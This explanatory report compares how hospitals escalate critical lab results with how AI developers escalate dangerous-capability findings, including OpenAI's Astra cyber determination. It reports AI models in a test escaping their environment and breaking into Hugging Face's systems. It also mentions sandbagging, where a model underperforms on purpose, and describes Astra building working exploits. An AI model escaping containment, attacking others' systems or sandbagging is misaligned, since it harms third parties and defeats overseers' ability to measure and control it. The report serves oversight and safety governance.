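# Escalating dangerous capability findings from AI evaluations: lessons from critical test results in medicine

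## Urgent test results in hospitals and in AI evaluations

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The testers who find such an ability usually lack the authority to respond to it. Executives, security staff and sometimes governments can pause a training run, restrict access to the model or hold back its release. Escalation means getting the evidence to them in time for them to act.

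In hospitals, too, a laboratory technician who measures a dangerously low blood sugar cannot treat the patient, and the doctor who can has not seen the result. Hospitals have run organized systems for reporting such results since about 1970, and researchers have measured how often these systems fail. The AI industry's rules are much newer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023.

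### What AI evaluations look for

A dangerous capability evaluation tests what a model could do on its own or enable a person or group to do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, contrasts this with an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. For example, a model that obeys a criminal's request for help is dangerous even though it isn't misaligned.

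The guide recommends measuring how far a model moves a specified actor toward a specified harm, since a model's skill matters less if the actor still lacks materials or equipment. Its biology examples show that the choice of test can change how alarming an evaluator's report is. In one study, people without expertise who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed its several stages.

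Developers decide in advance which results call for a response by setting capability thresholds. Anthropic's earlier definition, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes a level of ability at which keeping the existing safeguards would meaningfully increase risk, so the company needs stronger ones. Anthropic at first also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 but kept thresholds, and in May it revised the one for new chemical and biological weapons.

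OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. A Critical finding is therefore urgent even if no customer will use the model for months.

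OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026 with an unreleased model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments. A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

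- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal

OpenAI was no longer confident that Astra could not do either, though it had not shown that the model could. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

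A dangerous capability finding can therefore mean either that a model has demonstrated an ability or that evaluators could not rule it out. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in February 2026, when it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. Such determinations are much more open to dispute than a blood glucose reading.

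An evaluation incident, unlike a finding, involves a model under test taking unauthorized action in real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats that incident and the Astra finding as separate developments, and Astra took no part in the break-in. After an incident, the company has to contain the model and warn whoever it harmed, whereas a finding requires it to decide what to do with a model that may have harmed nobody yet. Some events call for both responses, because a model's escape from a test environment is also evidence of what it can do.

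### How critical results became a hospital duty

*The Origin and Evolution of Critical Laboratory Values* (Lundberg, 2023) traces the medical practice to one patient at the Los Angeles hospital where George Lundberg led the laboratories. In 1969 a young man came in unconscious with a cut on his scalp, and doctors admitted him to the neurosurgical service. His blood glucose was 6 milligrams per deciliter; a normal fasting level is roughly 70 to 100. The printed result reached the ward within two hours of the specimens' arrival at the laboratory. The doctors were busy with other seriously ill patients and did not notice it, and nobody on the ward told them, a failure that more accurate testing would not have prevented. An intern saw the result the next morning and gave glucose at once, but the brain damage was irreversible and the patient soon died.

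Lundberg's team responded with a short list of results, including glucose, potassium, blood oxygen and positive blood cultures. When one of these reached a dangerous level, a laboratory worker had to verify it quickly and then speak to a responsible person by telephone, not just leave a message. That person had to agree to find a physician who could act, and the laboratory recorded names and times. The list included only results that signaled a threat to life and that a doctor could act on quickly. The team later made a separate category, "vital values", for findings that matter as much but allow more time, such as a smear test that shows cervical cancer.

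The listed results were originally called "panic values". Critics objected that good doctors should never panic, and the name became "critical values". The broader term "critical results" also covers findings from scans and other diagnostic procedures.

Lundberg described the system in 1972 in *Medical Laboratory Observer* (MLO), a magazine without peer review, which printed it with a chart for laboratory bulletin boards. By his account, laboratories all over the United States adopted their own versions within weeks. In MLO's *Critical lab values* (2024), he adds that accreditation standards, regulations and laws later codified what laboratories were already doing. This history is the inventor's own recollection, and he writes that the system worked but gives no before-and-after figures. The rapid spread is good evidence that clinicians found the idea sensible, but weaker evidence that it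 saved lives.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires a laboratory to immediately alert whoever requested a test when the result indicates an imminent threat to life. If someone else is responsible for using the result, the laboratory must alert that person too.

### What the Joint Commission requires

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, made timely reporting of critical results one of its National Patient Safety Goals in 2005. Its laboratory edition for 2024, the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2023), describes critical results as ones that fall significantly outside the normal range and may indicate a life-threatening situation. The aim is to get them to the responsible licensed caregiver within an established time, so that the patient receives prompt treatment. Written procedures must cover:

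- the definition of critical results
- who reports them, and to whom
- the acceptable time between a result becoming available and someone reporting it

The organization must also evaluate whether its reporting is timely.

The requirement contains no numbers, so each hospital sets its own list and time window, and the accreditor's inspectors check the hospital against them. The time window ends when the result is reported. These elements don't require a hospital to record whether the recipient understood the result or treated the patient, so those steps depend on local policy.

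In January 2026 the Joint Commission moved the requirement for hospitals to a new chapter, the National Performance Goals, without changing its substance. The chapter replaced the National Patient Safety Goals for hospitals and holds the requirements that go beyond federal regulation (Joint Commission, July 2025 newsletter). The requirement is now numbered NPG.01.02.01, and it still calls for written procedures on the same three subjects and an evaluation of timeliness (Joint Commission, *National Performance Goals*, 2025). OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for surgical departments, reported that the new chapter introduced no new requirements. The laboratory program keeps the old number, NPSG.02.03.01 (Joint Commission, *2026 Laboratory National Patient Safety Goals (Easy-To-Read)*, 2026).

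A written duty has not guaranteed good practice. Fourteen years after the Joint Commission set the goal, its bulletin *Advancing safety with closed-loop communication of test results* (2019) acknowledged that implementation had been inconsistent. It cites a systematic review in which 6.8 to 62 percent of laboratory results had no follow-up. The review covered outpatient tests in general, so its figures do not measure failures with critical results.

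### Six steps from test to response

Lundberg's group also argued that a laboratory test has nine steps, from a doctor recognizing the need for the test to a doctor acting on the result, and that a breakdown at any step makes it a failed test. In its bulletin, the Joint Commission similarly considers communication complete only when someone has sent the result and someone else has received it, acknowledged it and acted on it.

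Handling an urgent result involves six steps. The pairing of hospital and company roles below is an inference from how each kind of organization describes its work.

| Step | In a hospital | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The laboratory's computer system flags a critical value | The evaluation team sees results at or near a capability threshold |
| Verify | Laboratory staff check the analysis and the patient's earlier results | Evaluators look for faults in the test and consult experts |
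| Notify | A technician calls the nurse or doctor responsible for the patient | The evaluation lead tells the safety body and the executives who control the model |
| Acknowledge | The recipient reads the result back | The recipient restates the finding and what it requires |
| Act | The doctor treats the patient | Executives pause work, strengthen safeguards or give reasons for doing neither |
| Close | Staff record the response | The safety body records the decision and checks that staff carried it out |

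The first three steps follow a routine at the University Hospital of Bellvitge in Spain, whose laboratory performs 3.5 million tests a year. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* describes how a red flag appears on the screen, staff check that the result is reliable, and a technician then notifies the person responsible for the patient. According to *Management of postanalytical processes in the clinical laboratory according to ISO 15189:2012*, a guide to the international standard for medical laboratories, staff should confirm calibration and control results and compare the value with the patient's history before they report it.

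Verification takes far longer for an AI model, because evaluators may need to repeat tests with better prompts, more tools or more time. If they reported a finding only after completing that work, the warning could come too late to be useful. OpenAI announced its Astra finding while it was still benchmarking the model. The phrase "cannot rule out" allowed the company to report its uncertainty before resolving it.

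Acknowledgement guards against messages getting lost unnoticed. Stanford Health Care's *Critical Values* requires the person who takes the laboratory's call to read the values back. The Joint Commission's bulletin describes a 47-year-old teacher whose screening mammogram showed a suspicious area. The radiologist who made the follow-up calls had received only the first page of a printed list, and the teacher's name was on the second. Her own doctor also missed the notification. The teacher understood that no call meant no problem, and learned a year later that she had stage 3 breast cancer. Her result was less urgent than a critical value, but an urgent report can get lost in the same way.

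AI companies have no single counterpart to the treating doctor, who both interprets a test result and acts on it. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards, while the company's leadership makes the decisions and a board committee oversees the process. If a report reaches only the advisory group, the people who receive it understand it but cannot order a pause. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and since April 2026 its policy has also required regular briefings for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

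### Where hospitals and AI companies differ

Hospitals handle critical results daily, so their staff get constant practice and each hospital can calculate how often it reports results late. AI companies rarely face a comparable finding. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI mentions one earlier case, from June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. A company with so few cases cannot learn from experience how often its escalation fails, which suggests it would have to rehearse the process.

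Clinicians usually welcome urgent reports. *Critical insights*, a study of reporting in a hematology laboratory, cites earlier research in which 95 percent of physicians considered urgent reports valuable and nearly two-thirds of the reports changed a clinical decision or treatment. An AI developer, however, may lose money by acting on an urgent finding. OpenAI halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that its expanded monitoring required roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored. OpenAI took these measures in response to both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding, so the finding accounts for only part of their cost. The finding also affected the product. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that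 only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power.

Competition adds to the pressure. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI did act on the Astra finding at some commercial cost, so commercial interest alone does not determine what a company will do. But an AI company could delay deliberately, whereas delays in hospitals are almost always accidental. Hospital procedures are designed for recipients who want to know the result, and probably offer little protection when a recipient does not.

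The people at risk from a model are also mostly outside the company that tests it. A patient with a critical result has a doctor who owes them a duty, and can ask what the test showed. Hugging Face had nobody inside OpenAI who owed it such a duty, and members of the public would not know there was a result to ask about.

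## Deciding which findings need an urgent report

Hospitals draw up lists of critical limits, the values beyond which laboratory staff must call someone. If staff called a doctor about every abnormal result, the dangerous ones would be hard to pick out, but if they called only about the most extreme results, they would miss patients whom a doctor could still help. AI developers face a similar choice about which test results should go straight to the people who can pause work on a model.

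### How laboratories choose critical limits

In *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol*, Delgado Rodríguez, Pastor García and colleagues (2019) point out that laboratories have no universal consensus or objective evidence to guide their lists of critical results. They studied their own hospital, Son Espases in Palma de Mallorca, which serves about 325,000 people. Laboratory staff and doctors there agreed on the critical limits, drawing on the medical literature and taking account of the diseases common in the region and the hospital's specialties.

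Too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart, so staff at Son Espases make an urgent call when the level rises above 6.5 millimoles per liter. The hospital considered lowering the limit to 6.0 but kept 6.5, partly to avoid too many calls. A patient at 6.2 is in the same danger under either limit, but would prompt an urgent call only at a hospital that uses the lower one.

Limits can also depend on the patient and on what the doctor already knows. The Palma list has different limits for women and men for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Staff phone troponin results only to the emergency room, and only the first abnormal one, because after that the doctors there already know about the problem. American hospitals also differ in the limits they set for common tests, according to *Laboratory Critical Values Policies and Procedures* (Howanitz and colleagues, 2002),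 a College of American Pathologists survey of 623 institutions.

In 2017 the Palma laboratory produced 5.4 million results, of which 5,601 were critical (about one in a thousand, or 15 a day). Staff reported 74 percent of the critical results by phone. For 14 results, they tried repeatedly to reach someone and failed; they generally chose not to call about the other unreported results. They phoned in 85 percent of critical results from the emergency room but only 41 percent of those from routine tests on hospital inpatients. Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues defend some filtering, because too many calls could make the truly urgent ones seem less important.

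Staff also used their judgment to phone about 50 results that were not on the list, for example when a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had risen sharply from normal in a short time. A list of fixed limits can miss a sudden change like that.

AI developers could copy both parts of this arrangement, with a fixed list of triggers and a duty to report any unexpected jump between one version of a model and the next. The freedom not to call is harder to copy, because a laboratory technician gains nothing by staying silent, while an evaluator may work for a company that wants to release the model. It would be safer to require evaluators to record each decision not to report, and why. These are inferences from hospital practice, and no study has tested them in an AI company.

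### Repeating a test before making the call

The laboratory at Son Espases repeats any test that gives a critical result before its computer system creates a request to notify someone. The repeat can catch an instrument error, but it makes the doctor wait. Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues suggest dropping it, citing earlier research in which it did not contribute to patient safety. The hospital's median notification time of four minutes excludes this delay, because the clock started only after the repeat.

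Lehman and colleagues (2014) measured that delay in *Utility of Repeat Testing of Critical Values*, a study of four common tests (glucose, potassium, white blood cells and platelets) at 86 laboratories. The second result rarely differed significantly from the first. In the slowest tenth of laboratories, the repeat typically took at least 17 to 21 minutes. A fifth of the laboratories reported at least one case in the previous year in which clinicians said a delayed result had harmed a patient's care. Lehman and colleagues concluded that routine repeats were unlikely to be clinically useful.

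Repeating a test on the same specimen cannot catch every kind of error. If red blood cells burst in the tube, they release potassium, and a second measurement will be as wrong as the first. The Palma staff check separately for damaged and contaminated specimens. Checking for a specific possible error is more useful than simply repeating the measurement.

### Reporting a preliminary finding or verifying it first

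An AI evaluation can go wrong in more ways than a potassium test. A model can score too high because its training data included the test questions and answers, or because the scoring program has a fault. It can also score too low. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may draw out more ability later. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound.

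These problems make verification more valuable for a model than for a blood specimen, and also much slower. Whether to report first depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a preliminary finding is real, *L* the harm from reporting a real finding late, and *C* the cost of reporting a false one. Reporting at once is better when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

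If a late report of a real finding would do ten times as much harm as a false report, the evaluator should report once the probability that the finding is real passes 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the two harms were equal, the evaluator should wait until the finding was more likely than not to be real.

By the same calculation, pausing a training run requires stronger evidence than giving a warning by telephone, because a pause is much more disruptive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. It recommends requiring technical teams to report capabilities well short of those that would trigger a pause.

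An early report must make clear that it is preliminary. Otherwise executives may treat an unverified score as settled, or lose confidence in the evaluators when later tests contradict it.

### Triggers in developers' frameworks

Developers use three kinds of trigger: fixed thresholds, early-warning levels set below them, and a rule that treats a threshold as crossed when evaluators can't rule that out. A company may use more than one.

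OpenAI defines its High and Critical thresholds in words, since no single test can show that a model could, for example, break into many well-defended systems. It also sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached one of those levels. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts. An indicative threshold works like a laboratory's critical limit, while the group's decision is more like a diagnosis.

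Fixed thresholds help only if people can tell when a model has crossed them. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that developers had not always defined theirs well. Only xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and it had not decided which scores would trigger particular responses.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provide for early-warning levels, called "alert thresholds", that flag when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. That year the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the dangerous level itself. OpenAI has a looser equivalent. It begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

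The right gap between the alert and the threshold depends on how fast scores rise, how often evaluators test, and how long safeguards take to build. Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous level corresponds to a score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month, tests take place every three months, and safeguards take two months to build. The alert should then be at 80 − 5 × (3 + 2) = 55. A model that scores just under 55 at one test will score almost 70 at the next, which sets off the alert and gives the company two months before the model reaches 80. This method fails if ability jumps suddenly. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that this could happen, and therefore recommends reports at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability.

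A "cannot rule out" standard is stricter, because the developer must act unless it has good evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It adds that a model that fails certain tests has probably not reached the threshold, but passing them does not show that it has.

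Anthropic used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not determined that the model had done so. This standard becomes harder to meet as models improve, because tests that once showed a model was too weak to be dangerous stop being informative when every new model passes them.

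Companies respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. In August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even without a commitment to pause, executives need to hear of a finding quickly, because someone has to decide whether the safeguards are strong enough.

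### The Astra determination

OpenAI applied the "cannot rule out" standard to Astra while the model was still in development. A few days of evaluations showed significant advances in cybersecurity and autonomous coding. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of August 6, 2026, and announced it the next day. In a later post, OpenAI dated the determination to August 7, a small discrepancy that matters if the delay is measured in hours.

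The pause did not cover all work on Astra, only activities that fell short of the stricter controls. These included isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to copy it. By OpenAI's account of August 18, the position was:

- Some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements and continued.
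- A significant number of other Astra and cyber-related workloads remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.
- The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, was on hold.

The company also began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools for any purpose. It had already required monitoring when its stronger models used tools in training and evaluations.

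The finding caused only part of the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week pause in some training to the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported that an OpenAI employee said at a security conference, in the same week as the Astra announcement, that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The work that OpenAI paused because Astra fell short of the new controls is better evidence of the finding's effect.

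On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than the company's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

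Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file, and it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but deciding whether it met the threshold still took judgment. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes expert tests on one browser and one operating system.

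Verification took 25 days from the public announcement, compared with about 20 minutes for a repeat blood test in a slow laboratory. If OpenAI had waited for the final designation before acting, Astra work that did not meet the new controls could have continued for more than three weeks. The later evidence confirmed the early warning, but one case is not enough to tell how often such warnings will be right.

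### Whether OpenAI should have stopped more

The main criticism of this response is that OpenAI's own framework called for a wider halt. If a model has Critical cyber capability, the April 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. That version did not yet contain such a standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

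On this reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7, even work that met the new controls. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* strengthens the argument, because if OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it cannot rule that out, Astra counted as Critical from the first announcement.

OpenAI held that development could continue wherever the stricter controls were in place. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment, Axios reported. The framework partly supports OpenAI's position. A separate passage, on models that have reached Critical capability or that the company forecasts will reach it, requires extra safeguards during development and does not mention a halt. OpenAI could also argue that its new controls were the safeguards the framework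 required it to specify.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and designated Astra Critical on September 1. After the designation, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was only a possible Critical case, so its defense now depends on whether the new controls meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described many of these controls publicly and judged that they reduced the risk enough for release. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, still describes a framework for documenting the safety of training runs as work in progress.

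The critics read the text more accurately, at least for the weeks before OpenAI had its new controls in place. The company had decided in advance when to stop, but not what would allow work to resume, so it had to decide that while the model was on hold. Lundberg's rule is that a doctor must be able to act quickly on a critical value. Similarly, each capability threshold should come with a response that staff can carry out the same night.

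### How rare dangers produce false alarms

Astra was one finding about one model. Automated monitors for evaluation incidents check far more activity, so even an accurate one can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company carries out 10,000 runs a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That makes about 10 false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If one run a month is dangerous and the monitor catches it, about 1 in 300 alarms is real. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any company's monitor.

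In general, the number of false alarms for each true one is

(harmless runs × false-alarm rate) ÷ (dangerous runs × share of them that the monitor catches).

The monitor in this example correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless runs, but dangerous runs are so rare that nearly all of its alarms are false. If every alarm paged the on-call staff, they would be paged about every two and a half hours, day and night. This can lead to alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts when most of them need no action.

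At Son Espases, by contrast, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues reviewed 100 critical results from emergency-room patients and found that doctors had taken corrective action in every case, such as starting treatment or ordering more tests. Among outpatients, doctors did so in 54 of 86 cases. Because these results so often lead to action, doctors there have good reason to take a call about one seriously.

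A second check can bring an AI company's alarms closer to that level. If it clears 99 percent of the false alarms, the 300 a month become three. But if it also wrongly clears one real case in ten, the company will miss a dangerous run about every ten months. This calculation holds only if the two checks make mistakes independently. If both use similar AI models to read the same record, the second may repeat the first one's errors.

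OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors monitor the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system sends people its highest-priority alert only if it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary.

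Capability findings need a different balance. If a developer tests 20 versions of its models in a year and wrongly reports a possible threshold crossing for 10 percent of them, its executives face two false reports a year, which is manageable. A broad "cannot rule out" standard therefore suits findings about whole models, but applying it to each of 10,000 daily runs would overwhelm the people who had to respond.

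### How severity levels change who is woken

AI developers sort alarms by severity, much as Lundberg's team separated critical values from the less urgent "vital values". Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff assess whether an event is a safety incident, decide how severe it is and notify the appropriate teams. A highest-priority monitoring alert pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can quickly establish that it is a false alarm.

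The table below extends this approach to cover capability findings as well as incidents. It is an illustration, not any developer's published policy. Each level would also need its own time limit.

| Level | Example | Who is told | Does anyone get woken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A score well below the early-warning level | The evaluation team, in its regular report | No |
| Early warning | A score above the early-warning level but clearly short of the capability threshold | The evaluation lead and the safety body | No |
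| Possible crossing | Evaluators cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold | The safety body and an executive who can pause work | Yes, if the model is running without the safeguards that the threshold requires |
| Active incident | A model has left its test environment | The safety, security and research staff on call, and an executive | Yes |

The third level depends on what the model is doing as well as on its score. A report about a dangerous model can usually wait until morning if nobody is running the model and its weights are secure, but a model working with tools and a network connection may do harm overnight. On the night of August 6, some work on Astra did not meet the controls that OpenAI was about to require, so the finding would have justified waking an executive under this scheme.

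When staff disagree about the level or lack the evidence to choose one, they could start with the higher level and lower it as they learn more. A single evaluator should be able to raise the level without permission, but lowering it should require agreement from a second person who is not responsible for the model's release date.

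## Who inside the company must be told

An urgent report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it, so Lundberg's staff had to speak to a responsible person instead of leaving a message. A responsible person has the authority to act, so they don't have to pass the report on, and the duty to act, so they are less likely to assume that a colleague is dealing with it.

### Removing the people in between

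At Baystate Health System in Massachusetts, laboratory calls used to go to whoever answered the ward's telephone, who might be a clerk. That person told the patient's nurse, and the nurse told a doctor. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement*, an article about the Joint Commission's 2004 goals, describes a pilot in which the laboratory called the patient's nurse directly. The nurse then acted on a doctor's existing orders or contacted a clinician who could act.

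James Nichols, Baystate's director of clinical chemistry, reported that doctors took action significantly sooner, but he gave no figures and was judging his own hospital's pilot. Simple arithmetic supports his report. If each person passes a message on promptly and correctly 95 percent of the time, the message gets through 95 percent of the time with one handoff, 90 percent with two, and 86 percent with three.

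The standing orders matter as much as the shorter route. A nurse normally can't prescribe treatment, but can start it at once if a doctor has authorized it in advance. An AI company could likewise authorize its on-call staff to pause a run under stated conditions without first finding an executive. This is an inference from one hospital's pilot.

Son Espases, the hospital in Palma, also calls the professional who is looking after the patient, and its computer system records who took the call. Outpatient results are harder to report because the doctor who ordered the test may have gone home. If the laboratory can't reach that doctor, it calls 061, the emergency health service. Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues write that this considerably reduced the number of failed notifications, especially for outpatients, though they give no earlier figures. Of the 14 failures in 2017, only one involved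 an outpatient.

As a last resort, Louisiana State University's hospital in Shreveport asked the sheriff's office to go to a patient's house if a result suggested that the patient was there and in immediate danger. The Spanish backup comes closer to a true responsible recipient, because an ambulance crew can begin treatment, while a deputy can only find the patient.

### Results that nobody owns

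Test results often get lost when responsibility for a patient passes to someone else. Roy, Poon, Karson and colleagues (2005), in *Patient Safety Concerns Arising from Test Results That Return after Hospital Discharge*, followed 2,644 consecutive patients who left two American teaching hospitals. For 1,095 of them (41 percent), a total of 2,033 test results arrived after discharge. Doctors who reviewed these results judged that 191 might require action.

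The researchers then asked the patients' hospital doctors about 155 of the results and received replies about 105. The doctors had been unaware of 65 of these 105 results. They agreed that 24 of the 65 required action, and that eight required it urgently. The study did not measure how many patients came to harm, and a family doctor may have seen some of the results. But in those 65 cases, the doctor who knew why the patient had been in the hospital had not seen the result.

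The same gap can occur when a model moves from a research team to a product team while evaluations are still running. The researchers may assume the product team will read the late results, but the product team may not know any are due. By inference from the hospital study, a handover should include a list of unfinished evaluations and the name of the person who will receive each result.

*Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* (2019) is a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, then the national body for investigating failures in patient care. The investigation began with a 76-year-old woman whose chest X-ray showed possible lung cancer. Nobody followed it up, and her diagnosis came late. The investigators recommended national principles for deciding which findings need an alert, and a simpler shared system for coding those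 alerts. They also wanted the health service to consider notifying patients digitally, which would give every result a second recipient with a strong personal reason to ask what happened next. This kind of investigation can explain how a finding gets lost, but not how often it happens.

Sometimes laboratory staff don't know whom to call. In 2015, Fei, Zhao and colleagues sent questionnaires to 1,589 Chinese hospital laboratories, and 973 replied (*National survey on current situation of critical value reporting in 973 laboratories*, 2017). Of these, 961 had a policy for reporting critical values. The table shows how often the laboratories gave each of the main reasons for failing to report a critical value.

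| Reason | Inpatients | Outpatients | Emergency patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff omitted the report | 111 | 32 | 49 | 192 |
| The call or message did not connect | 104 | 51 | 37 | 192 |
| The request form lacked the clinician's contact details | 82 | 66 | 44 | 192 |

The three totals are equal, but the pattern differs by type of patient. Missing contact details were the most common reason for outpatients and the least common for inpatients, whose ward the laboratory can call.

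More than half of the laboratories recorded no unreported critical values. In the worst 5 percent, at least 6.7 percent of inpatients' critical values went unreported. The laboratories supplied their own figures, and almost 40 percent of those invited did not reply, so the true rates may be higher.

Missing contact details are the easiest of these failures to prevent. An AI company can refuse to start an evaluation until someone has entered the names and telephone numbers of the responsible recipient and a backup. A laboratory, by contrast, has to accept a specimen with an incomplete form because a patient is waiting.

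### Who decides at three AI companies

OpenAI has one route for incidents and another for capability findings. Automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press may reveal a possible incident, and staff then follow the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The most severe monitoring alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiments concerned, according to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

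A capability finding goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership. Before a release, the group reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. In a February update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. That power is less useful for a model like Astra, which caused concern while it was still in development.

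Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives a larger role to a single safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant development and deployment decisions and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. Internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, collect criticism from colleagues, and send the report and the criticism to the chief executive and the officer, who make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

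The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves when Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring more signatures is sensible here because the argument is commercially convenient.

Anthropic's published procedure works better for deliberate decisions than for emergencies. It does not specify whom an evaluator should call if an alarming result arrives on a Saturday night. The company may have internal instructions for that, but outsiders can't check them.

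Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) describes the steps more clearly than the people involved. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the dangerous level, consulting internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. For low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on this version, welcomes several changes but criticizes the new governance section as thin.

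Google (2026) names two bodies in its annual report on responsible AI. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and the AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The table sets the published arrangements side by side.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Internal experts, with outside experts as needed |
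| Who decides | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum, for releases |
| Who can stop a run at once | Paged staff, after a severe monitoring alert | No on-call role in the policy | No on-call role in the framework's risk management process |
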